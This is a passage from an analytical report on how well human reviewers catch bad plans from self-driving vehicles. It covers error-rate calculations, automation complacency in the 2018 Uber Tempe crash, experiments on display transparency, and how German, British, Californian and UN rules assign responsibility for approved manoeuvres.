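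The falling hit rate also cancels some of the benefit of better software. Between the second and third rows, the software makes a tenth as many bad plans, but the number that get past the reviewers falls only from 10 to 4. A smaller improvement in the software could even let more bad plans through. If the software halved its bad plans from 100 to 50 but the hit rate fell from 90 to 75 per cent, 12 or 13 would get past the reviewers instead of 10.

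### What the vehicle would have done anyway

If the vehicle would carry out its plan even without a response from the reviewer, approving a bad plan adds no danger. Review can prevent bad actions, but a needless rejection may be risky, for instance where a lane is about to end.

If the vehicle would otherwise stay stopped, a wrong approval creates a bad action that would not have happened. The benefit of review in this case is that it lets vehicles with good plans move, so it helps when:

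(1 − p) × (1 − f) × C > p × (1 − h) × L + D

C now stands for the cost of leaving a vehicle stopped when it could safely have gone. With 100 bad plans in 100,000 and the original hit rate of 90 per cent, reviewers release 98,901 vehicles with good plans and 10 with bad ones. Review is therefore better than leaving every vehicle stopped unless a bad plan is more than about 8,900 times as harmful as a needless wait. The vehicle should go without asking if L is below 122 times C, ask if L is between 122 and 8,900 times C, and stay stopped if L is higher.

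Vehicles usually stop and request review because their software has low confidence, so more of their plans are probably bad. If one plan in ten is bad, the same reviewers wrongly approve 1,000 plans in 100,000, and requesting review is better than staying stopped only if L is less than 79 times C. With a hit rate of 60 per cent, the limit falls to 20 times C. Driving past a school bus that is loading children, as the Waymo car did in Austin, is probably far more than 79 times as bad as waiting needlessly for one. A car with such low confidence about a bus should therefore need answers from more than one person before it moves.

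### Why people miss bad plans

A reviewer can miss a bad plan by not paying attention, or by looking at it and not seeing what is wrong. Both are more likely when the automation is good.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cited vigilance research by Mackworth from 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people in industrial plants cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that plants need automatic alarms to detect unlikely faults, but asked who would notice if an alarm stopped working. She also noted that requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Drivers could confirm lane changes just as inattentively.

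The half-hour limit may not apply directly to driving, because a road changes constantly while a control panel may show the same values for hours. But a driver who finds the traffic interesting may still not check the car's plans if they have been fine for months.

Bainbridge also thought that some monitoring jobs were impossible even for someone who was paying attention. Companies install automation because it does a job better than people, and then ask a person to check it. If the computer considers more factors than the person can, and does so faster, the person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Someone reviewing a lane change, for example, can't repeat the planner's calculations but can see whether the gap looks too small. Bainbridge argued that for people to check the details, the computer has to make its decisions in a way and at a speed that they can follow, even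 if another method would be more efficient.

People also have some reason to demand stronger evidence before they reject a plan from a system that is nearly always right. Suppose a reviewer notices a dark shape in the next lane that might be a motorcycle, and such a shape is 50 times as likely to appear with a bad plan as with a good one. The plan is then 93 per cent likely to be bad if one plan in five is bad, but only 5 per cent likely if one in 1,000 is. A reviewer who just wants to be right as often as possible will reject the plan in the first case and approve it in the second. But if approving a bad plan is 1,000 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the reviewer should reject it in both cases.

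Scoring reviewers on their share of correct answers therefore encourages them to miss rare errors. If one plan in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9 per cent of the time, while the careful reviewers in the first example are right only about 99 per cent of the time.

Even an attentive reviewer with good judgement can't detect a fault that is invisible in the data they see. If 30 per cent of bad plans come from objects that the sensors missed, and a remote assistant sees only a picture built from those sensors, even a perfect reviewer catches only 70 per cent of bad plans. A driver has a separate view through the windscreen, but fog or a lorry can hide a motorcycle from both the driver and the cameras.

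Reviewers may also miss a bad plan because the software reasons as they do. According to a 2024 review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, people seem to accept proposals more often and answer them faster when a system processes information in a similar way to them. This makes the system easier to supervise, but if a planner judges gaps in traffic the way its driver does, it may also make the mistakes the driver is least likely to notice.

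### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to correct its mistakes. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
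|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detected the pedestrian, but it never classified her correctly |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a bend, and an attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was imminent and held back its brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

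The software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it treated her as a new object and did not use her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start reacting in time.

The operator had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip and had spent nearly a third of it looking down. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Shorter shifts would probably not have prevented the crash, because her attention had not faded after a long period of careful watching.

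The NTSB attributes the operator's distraction to automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully than they should, typically because it seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators often encountered people crossing outside a crosswalk, but the cars presumably seldom failed this seriously. Complacency may not be the whole explanation, since she also deliberately broke the rules by watching television. In the roughly ten months before the crash, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy, even though supervisors seldom checked the videos from inside the cars.

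Relying on the operator also weakened the car's automatic protection. Uber's software delayed emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm and to give the operator time to take over. After that, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. If a developer weakens an automatic safeguard because a person is there to step in, the lost protection counts against the safety benefit of human review.

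Ordinary drivers show similar behaviour. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on a driver assistance system were part of the probable cause of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018. The 2021 studies that Mütze cites against system-initiated lane changes also suggest that drivers pay less attention as they use the system more, but the studies did not measure how many of the car's mistakes the drivers missed.

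### Experiments that count wrong approvals

Researchers can measure a hit rate, the share of bad plans that reviewers catch, only if they know which plans are bad. Several laboratory experiments meet this condition by having people choose an uncrewed vehicle for a military mission. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people, most of them students, each judged 120 such missions.

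A computer compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, then recommended one. It sometimes left out something on the route, such as a thunderstorm, or miscalculated its effect. Participants could find these errors by comparing the recommendation with a map. They had up to a minute to accept the recommended vehicle or choose the other one. The computer's information and advice were fully correct in 65 per cent of missions for half the participants and in 90 per cent for the other half. All participants saw the computer's scores for each vehicle, and some also saw how it had calculated them.

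Among participants who saw the calculations, the hit rate was 76 per cent with the less reliable computer and 65 per cent with the more reliable one. This fits the theory that people check less when a system makes fewer mistakes. But reliability made no significant difference among those who saw only the scores, or across all participants, so the experiment is only weak evidence that better automation lowers the hit rate. The low hit rates are more worrying than the difference between them. Even at 76 per cent, people missed about a quarter of bad plans, although errors were far more common than they should be in a car and participants had much more time than a driver would.

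Driving studies also suggest that people are more likely to miss bad proposals when they are rare. In Walch and colleagues' study, where a third of the proposals were illegal, drivers had a hit rate of 85 per cent. In the overtaking study, the one unsafe moment to overtake came after 12 trials with a clear road, and only 12 of 32 drivers waited or cancelled in time. The studies are hard to compare because the overtaking task was also more urgent and gave drivers a worse view, so the rarity of bad proposals can't explain the whole difference.

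Showing people how the computer reached its recommendation seems to help them accept good plans more than it helps them reject bad ones. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments that used much the same task. More detailed displays made people faster and more accurate overall, lowered their workload and raised their trust. Accuracy improved because people accepted more good plans, but they did not reject a larger share of bad ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the computer.

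Tatasciore and colleagues also tested whether people would use the details more carefully if they could choose when to see them. Participants chose to see them in only about 40 per cent of missions, mostly the ones they thought were difficult, and were no better at judging the plans. They were also no more accurate when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus, although an earlier study with the same kind of bonus had found that larger penalties helped.

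In the first of the two new experiments, people rejected between 8 and 12 per cent of good plans, much more than the 1 per cent assumed earlier. If reviewers rejected 8 per cent of good plans and 65 per cent of bad ones, then in a set of 100,000 plans with 100 bad ones, they would stop 65 bad plans and 7,992 good ones. Fewer than one rejection in 100 would be correct. In practice, reviewers who rarely saw a bad plan would probably reject fewer plans, both good and bad.

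Some other studies found more benefit from detailed displays. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), a computer recommended plans for a group of uncrewed vehicles, and its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight. Operators performed better the more the display explained, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. One likely reason is that the computer's errors involved outside information, such as the commander's intentions, so an explanation could help operators see what it had not considered. A study by Hussein et al., described in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, also found a benefit with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based mainly on the swarm's reliability made people depend on it more, while trust based on its transparency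 made them reject more of its mistakes.

Ship navigators are closer to drivers because they judge real traffic. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators were asked to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. This tests whether navigators understand the system, which they need to do before they can find its mistakes, but a navigator who understands a bad plan may still not reject it. A related study, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024), found that extra layers of information did not improve every level of navigators' awareness. Navigators preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next, but they also tended to make decisions passively.

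*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment with a computer that was right 75 per cent of the time, found that explaining the computer's recommendation made people more accurate, but displaying its confidence did not. A confidence figure can alert a reviewer that a plan may be wrong, but it doesn't show which part to check.

### Asking about fewer plans

The calculations suggest that a vehicle should ask about fewer plans, and about ones that are more likely to be bad. If an automatic monitor flags half of the 100 bad plans and 1 per cent of the good ones, and the vehicle asks only about those, reviewers get 1,049 questions instead of 100,000. About one in 21 concerns a bad plan. With the original hit rate and false rejection rate, reviewers stop 45 bad plans and only 10 good ones. Review is then worthwhile even if a bad plan is only 2.6 times as harmful as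 a needless rejection.

The drawback is that 55 bad plans go ahead, compared with 10 if people review every plan and catch 90 per cent of the bad ones. Reviewing everything is better if a bad plan is more than about 240 times as harmful as a needless rejection. If so many questions caused reviewers to catch only 60 per cent of bad plans, the threshold would be about 730 times.

People may also rely too much on a monitor. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a 2007 paper, warns that people may keep depending on an alerting aid when its reliability falls below about 75 per cent, even if they would do better to ignore it. A driver who expects the car to flag every doubtful plan may stop watching the others. Flagging only doubtful plans is therefore safer for remote assistants, who don't see the other plans anyway, than for drivers who are supposed to supervise every plan.

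### Planted errors and second reviewers

A company could also plant bad plans among the real ones. For remote assistants this is fairly easy, since the company can insert a recorded scene with a known answer, and no vehicle moves if the assistant gets it wrong. In a car, the system would have to propose an unsafe lane change and then block it if the driver agreed. That would distract the driver and could frighten them.

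Planting errors among the questions would show reviewers bad plans more often and let the company measure what share of them reviewers catch. If reviewers catch around 90 per cent, the company needs about 36 bad plans to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. If one plan in 1,000 is bad, reviewers would have to answer 36,000 real questions to see that many. If one question in 50 were planted, 1,800 questions would be enough. But the result would apply only to errors like the planted ones, and reviewers might learn to recognise those while still missing others.

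Bainbridge advised against artificially increasing the number of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. She described a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Distrust could also make reviewers reject more good plans. If planted errors raised the false rejection rate from 1 to 2 per cent, they would cause another 999 needless rejections in 100,000 plans. A company could limit this by telling reviewers straight afterwards that an error was planted. It would also need to plant errors regularly, since Victor and colleagues' test-track study suggests that a single one may have little lasting effect.

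A second reviewer would raise the share of bad plans caught from 90 to 99 per cent if either reviewer could reject a plan and they made mistakes independently. The second reviewer would stop nine more bad plans, but would also needlessly reject 989 more good ones and double the number of questions. On the earlier assumptions, adding the second reviewer is worthwhile if a bad plan is more than about 1,200 times as harmful as a needless rejection.

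A second reviewer helps much less if both reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose that 8 of the 10 bad plans the first reviewer misses look fine on the screen. A second reviewer using the same screen can catch only the other two, so a bad plan has to be about 5,500 times as harmful as a needless rejection to justify the second review. Each reviewer may also check less carefully because the other is there. If each reviewer's hit rate fell from 90 to 68 per cent, the two together would catch no more bad plans than one careful reviewer.

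Uber's test cars originally carried two operators. The second sat in the passenger seat and used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. The NTSB concluded that this removed a safeguard and added to the remaining operator's work, because she now also had to look at a tablet. A second operator could have spotted the pedestrian or reminded the first of her responsibilities, and would surely have noticed the television programme. The main benefit of a second operator might have been to keep the first watching the road.

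When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it brought back the second operator and installed a camera to monitor the first. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, a chime sounded and a supervisor received a report. Uber also limited each person to four hours behind the wheel per shift, with a break after two. The NTSB considered the second operator and the camera a start in fixing the poor oversight. Uber's experience doesn't show how much either helped, because the company also reduced the cars' top speed from 45 to 25 mph, limited them to a one-mile loop and changed the software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the pedestrian without the operator's help.

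A camera can get people to look at more plans, but Victor and colleagues' study suggests that it won't necessarily improve their judgement. Some drivers in the study watched the obstacle and still hit it.

### Giving the reviewer an independent view

Reviewers are most useful when they know something the software doesn't, as the operators in Mercado and colleagues' study did. A driver may see further than the car's sensors, and a remote assistant may spot a cone on the video that the software missed. A company could also give its assistants sources that don't depend on the vehicle, such as a city's list of road closures or a nearby car's cameras. These could reveal faults that a second person looking at the same screen would miss.

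The order in which reviewers see information may matter too. Reviewers who see the vehicle's plan first may look for reasons to agree with it. The interface could instead show the junction and ask whether it is clear before revealing the plan. This would force reviewers to form an opinion, but it would take longer and could create the same double work that Ephrath found. The extra few seconds would often be worth it when the vehicle is stopped and the question is difficult, but a driver with three seconds to veto a lane change doesn't have time to answer a question before checking the plan.

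## Who is responsible for a manoeuvre that a person approved or did not stop

A driver with three seconds to veto a lane change may well fail to stop a bad one, but is still responsible for it under UN Regulation 171. The rules for driverless vehicles mostly hold a company or the vehicle's keeper responsible first. They are less clear about whether a remote assistant who approved the manoeuvre is responsible, partly because companies and their critics disagree about whether an assistant takes part in driving.

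### The person in the driver's seat

UNECE holds the driver responsible whether the driver or the system starts a manoeuvre, on the grounds that a driver assistance system never takes over the whole driving task. The manufacturer must design a system that starts manoeuvres to follow national traffic rules, but when the driver starts one, the system only assists and doesn't ensure that the manoeuvre is legal.

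UN Regulation 171 sets conditions for approving vehicles, and UNECE doesn't intend it to impose requirements on drivers. National law determines who pays for a crash and who has committed an offence. Under Germany's *Road Traffic Act* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2021, official translation), the keeper, meaning the person or company that runs the vehicle and usually its owner, must pay for injuries and damage regardless of fault, except in cases of force majeure. The driver is also liable unless the damage wasn't their fault. A driver who had no realistic chance to veto a lane change might therefore escape liability as the driver, but would still be liable as the keeper if the car was their own.

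Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. While an authorised feature is driving autonomously, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives. Exceptions to this immunity include unpaid tolls and tampering with the equipment.

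The immunity also normally ends when the time allowed for responding to a takeover request runs out. The UK government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* notes that an existing UN regulation on automated lane keeping gives the user at least ten seconds to respond. A user-in-charge may therefore look away from the road, yet has more than three times as long to respond as a supervising driver with three seconds' notice. The immunity still applies if the car hands back control too late for even a careful driver to prevent an offence.

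The Act's immunity rules don't mention a user who approves a manoeuvre. Read literally, they would protect someone who taps "yes" to overtaking and leaves the steering to the car, because that person isn't controlling its motion. But a car that relied on the user to check for oncoming traffic, as in Walch and colleagues' overtaking study, might not qualify as self-driving.

### Germany's technical supervisor

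German law defines a separate role for the person who approves a driverless vehicle's manoeuvres. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the German text of the Road Traffic Act with amendments up to May 2026, calls this role "technical supervision". The supervisor must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it. The vehicle's keeper can delegate the role, according to the Library of Congress (2021).

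| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Make a safe stop if it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule; propose a way to continue and send the supervisor data to judge it; refuse a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people; make a safe stop if the connection fails |
| Technical supervisor | Assess the proposed manoeuvre and approve it if the conditions are met; deactivate the driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary; contact the passengers after a safe stop |
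| Keeper | Maintain the vehicle; make sure that someone carries out the supervisor's duties; store data about the vehicle's operation |

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The vehicle stops and proposes the manoeuvre. The supervisor has to approve it if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic. If the video is too blurred to show oncoming cars, the supervisor has no duty to approve, and the vehicle can stay where it is. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, so they have no legal duty to catch a mistake that the vehicle never reports.

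A German supervisor's duties concern manoeuvres, so the vehicle has to present the manoeuvre it plans. The supervisor would therefore know more about the effect of an answer than the Waymo assistant in Austin, who had to say whether a school bus had active signals. German law doesn't cover a vehicle that requests only a fact and then selects the manoeuvre itself. If a vehicle did this, it would be hard to argue that the supervisor had approved the manoeuvre.

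If the approved manoeuvre causes a crash, the keeper has to pay regardless of fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for damage to property. These limits are twice those for an ordinary car. The law describes these vehicles as driving without a human driver, so the rule on drivers' liability doesn't seem to apply to the supervisor. A careless supervisor could presumably still be liable under the general rules on negligence.

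The keeper must also record how often and when the supervisor approved manoeuvres, the connection delay, and the commands sent to the vehicle. People with a legal claim after a crash can demand the records they need for it. These records could show whether an approval came before the vehicle moved and how old the supervisor's information was. But the required data doesn't include the pictures the supervisor saw, and without them it may be impossible to tell a careless approval from a reasonable one.

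### Britain and California put companies first

For journeys without a user-in-charge, the British Act divides responsibility between two roles, both of which one company may be able to fill. The authorised self-driving entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive safely and legally. The licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. If an assistant mistakenly told a car that a red light was green, the operator would probably be responsible for the assistant's mistake, and the self-driving entity for software that acted on it.

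The car would also have committed a "traffic infraction", which the Act defines as anything that would be an offence if a person had been in control. The government could then restrict, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation without having to show that anyone had acted carelessly. The assistant doesn't have the immunity of a user-in-charge, because a user-in-charge has to be in the vehicle.

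Most of this is not yet in practical use. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's July summary, reports that the rules on permits for passenger services took effect in May, but much of the rest depends on regulations not yet made. The government plans to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. The call for evidence anticipates that operators may need to assist vehicles remotely and perhaps drive them to a limited extent.

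California regulates remote assistants more directly, under rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026 and is phasing in. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that remote assistants and remote drivers both need training and a valid driving licence, and that remote drivers must also have held the licence for three years and have a clean record. The DMV has confirmed that foreign licences count, so an assistant in the Philippines can qualify.

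Since 1 July 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, police have been able to give the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance if a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer reports a danger of injury. There is no set penalty. The DMV can respond to safety problems by limiting a company's fleet, area or hours, which could cost the company far more than a fine. However, according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear what the DMV will do about a notice.

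The notice has to confirm that the automated system was engaged but, according to the Assembly's description, doesn't have to record whether an assistant had just answered a question. Companies must file regular reports on collisions, hard braking and vehicles that someone had to retrieve or drive away, but apparently not on how many questions assistants answered. German keepers have to record every approval, so authorities there should find it easier to see how much a vehicle depends on people.

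### The new UN regulation barely defines remote help

UNECE adopted its first regulation on automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185, on 24 June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the regulation relies less on fixed tests than on monitoring vehicles on the road and on a safety case, which is the manufacturer's structured argument that the system is safe. An approval authority could therefore ask a manufacturer to show that its remote assistance is safe.

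The regulation defines few terms that the authority can use to do this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the April draft referred to something "remote" 19 times but defined only "remote termination". It also summarises a proposal to distinguish remote monitoring, assistance and intervention in the regulation's next version. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the final changes before the vote mentions no such definitions. Until UNECE adds them, two manufacturers could describe the same work in different terms, and national law will have to determine who is responsible for it.

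| Rules | Legal status | Who is responsible for a bad manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | In force since September 2024, with later amendments | The driver |
| German Road Traffic Act | Rules on driverless vehicles added in July 2021 | The keeper pays damages; the supervisor has separate duties |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in May 2024; mostly awaiting further regulations | The self-driving entity and the licensed operator |
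| California's DMV rules | Adopted in April 2026; phased in | The manufacturer receives the notice |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted in June 2026 | Left to national law where an assistant is involved |

### Does an assistant take part in driving?

Waymo told a Senate committee on 4 February 2026 that its assistants "provide guidance; they do not remotely drive the vehicles". It also described their input as just one more piece of information for a car that is always in charge of the driving task. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that this does not address whether the assistants perform part of the driving, which a person can do without steering. If a car needs the colour of a traffic light and a person supplies it, he argues, that person has completed the driving task. Someone pressing an accelerator pedal is still driving, even though the pedal also provides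 only one of many inputs to a modern car's computer.

Miller, by contrast, argues in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (2026) that the software remains responsible for what the car does, because it checks a remote assistant's advice against what its own sensors detect and can refuse it. He compares assistants to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft without flying them, and considers asking for help a sign of good design. He accepts that remote help from another country makes accountability and oversight harder.

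Under the standard definitions, the assistant in Austin could count as either a remote driver or a remote assistant. The DMV's draft *Express Terms* (January 2026) counts recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, and California defines a remote driver as someone who performs even part of that task in real time. The assistant did so when judging whether the bus had active signals. But the definition of a remote assistant also fits, because the assistant gave the car information it needed to continue.

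SAE's own example of remote assistance, the empty bag in the lane, has the same problem. The person both recognises the object and releases the car, but SAE classes this as assistance. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department aligned both definitions with SAE's standard after comments from the industry. Waymo's description therefore fits current usage better, but that doesn't show that the assistant has only a small part in the decision.

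Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to SAE Level 2 for some tens of seconds while it gets help. This is less convincing, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road and correct the car at any moment. An assistant who answers one question and moves on to another vehicle does neither. Koopman's objection to Waymo's statement that the car is responsible for its own driving is stronger. A car is not a legal person, so a company or an individual has to be responsible for it.

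Calling the assistant a driver wouldn't settle what they must do to answer carefully. A driving licence shows that someone knows the traffic rules, but not that they can judge a flashing light on video. The German approach is probably more useful because it gives the person who approves a manoeuvre specific duties, whether or not they count as a driver.

The United States has no comparable federal duties yet. On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked the head of NHTSA to investigate how companies use remote assistance. He wrote that assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup, but that their qualifications and the companies' standards vary widely. He was also working on legislation to regulate them, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. NHTSA's inquiry into whether Waymo's software update stopped its cars from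 passing school buses is much narrower than the investigation he requested.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can take the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, at that person's expense.

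Her argument applies most clearly to an attentive driver with too little time. Suppose a car announces a lane change three seconds in advance while another car is approaching quickly from behind. On the earlier illustrative figures, a driver who is watching the road needs 2.5 seconds to object. If this driver takes one second longer to judge the other car's speed, the veto comes half a second too late. The driver is still responsible under UN Regulation 171, even though the driver wasn't careless and the manufacturer chose how much notice to give.

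A driver who was reading a phone also objects too late, but could have prevented the problem by watching the road. This driver deserves some of the blame, even if the notice was too short for anyone to respond in time. The distracted driver's late veto and an attentive driver's might look identical in a record of button presses, so an investigator would need the car's data on where the driver was looking to tell them apart.

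The assistant in Austin had more control than either driver, because the car had already stopped and Waymo's assistants can replay the video before they answer. But Waymo, not the assistant, chose the wording of the question and decided that a single "No" would send the car past the bus. If the company only retrained that assistant, the next wrong answer could have the same result.

The crash in Tempe shows how unevenly blame can fall. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her case only partly fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, since she was watching television and an attentive operator would have had time to react. But it was Uber that decided to weaken the car's emergency braking and remove the second operator.

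One reply to Elish is that drivers would have less reason to watch the road if the law excused everyone who missed the chance to veto a manoeuvre. This is plausible for someone tempted to pick up a phone, and UNECE depends on drivers staying involved. But the evidence that responsibility also improves people's judgement is weak. Victor and colleagues taught 60 drivers that they would have to brake or steer around obstacles themselves, and 16 still hit one. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, people judged plans no more accurately when mistakes cost them more money, although an earlier study had found that larger penalties helped.

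The same argument about incentives applies to companies. Even under threat of blame, a driver can't lengthen the notice and an assistant can't rewrite the question. The manufacturer or operator can do both, and has more reason to if it shares responsibility when a person with too little time or information makes a mistake.
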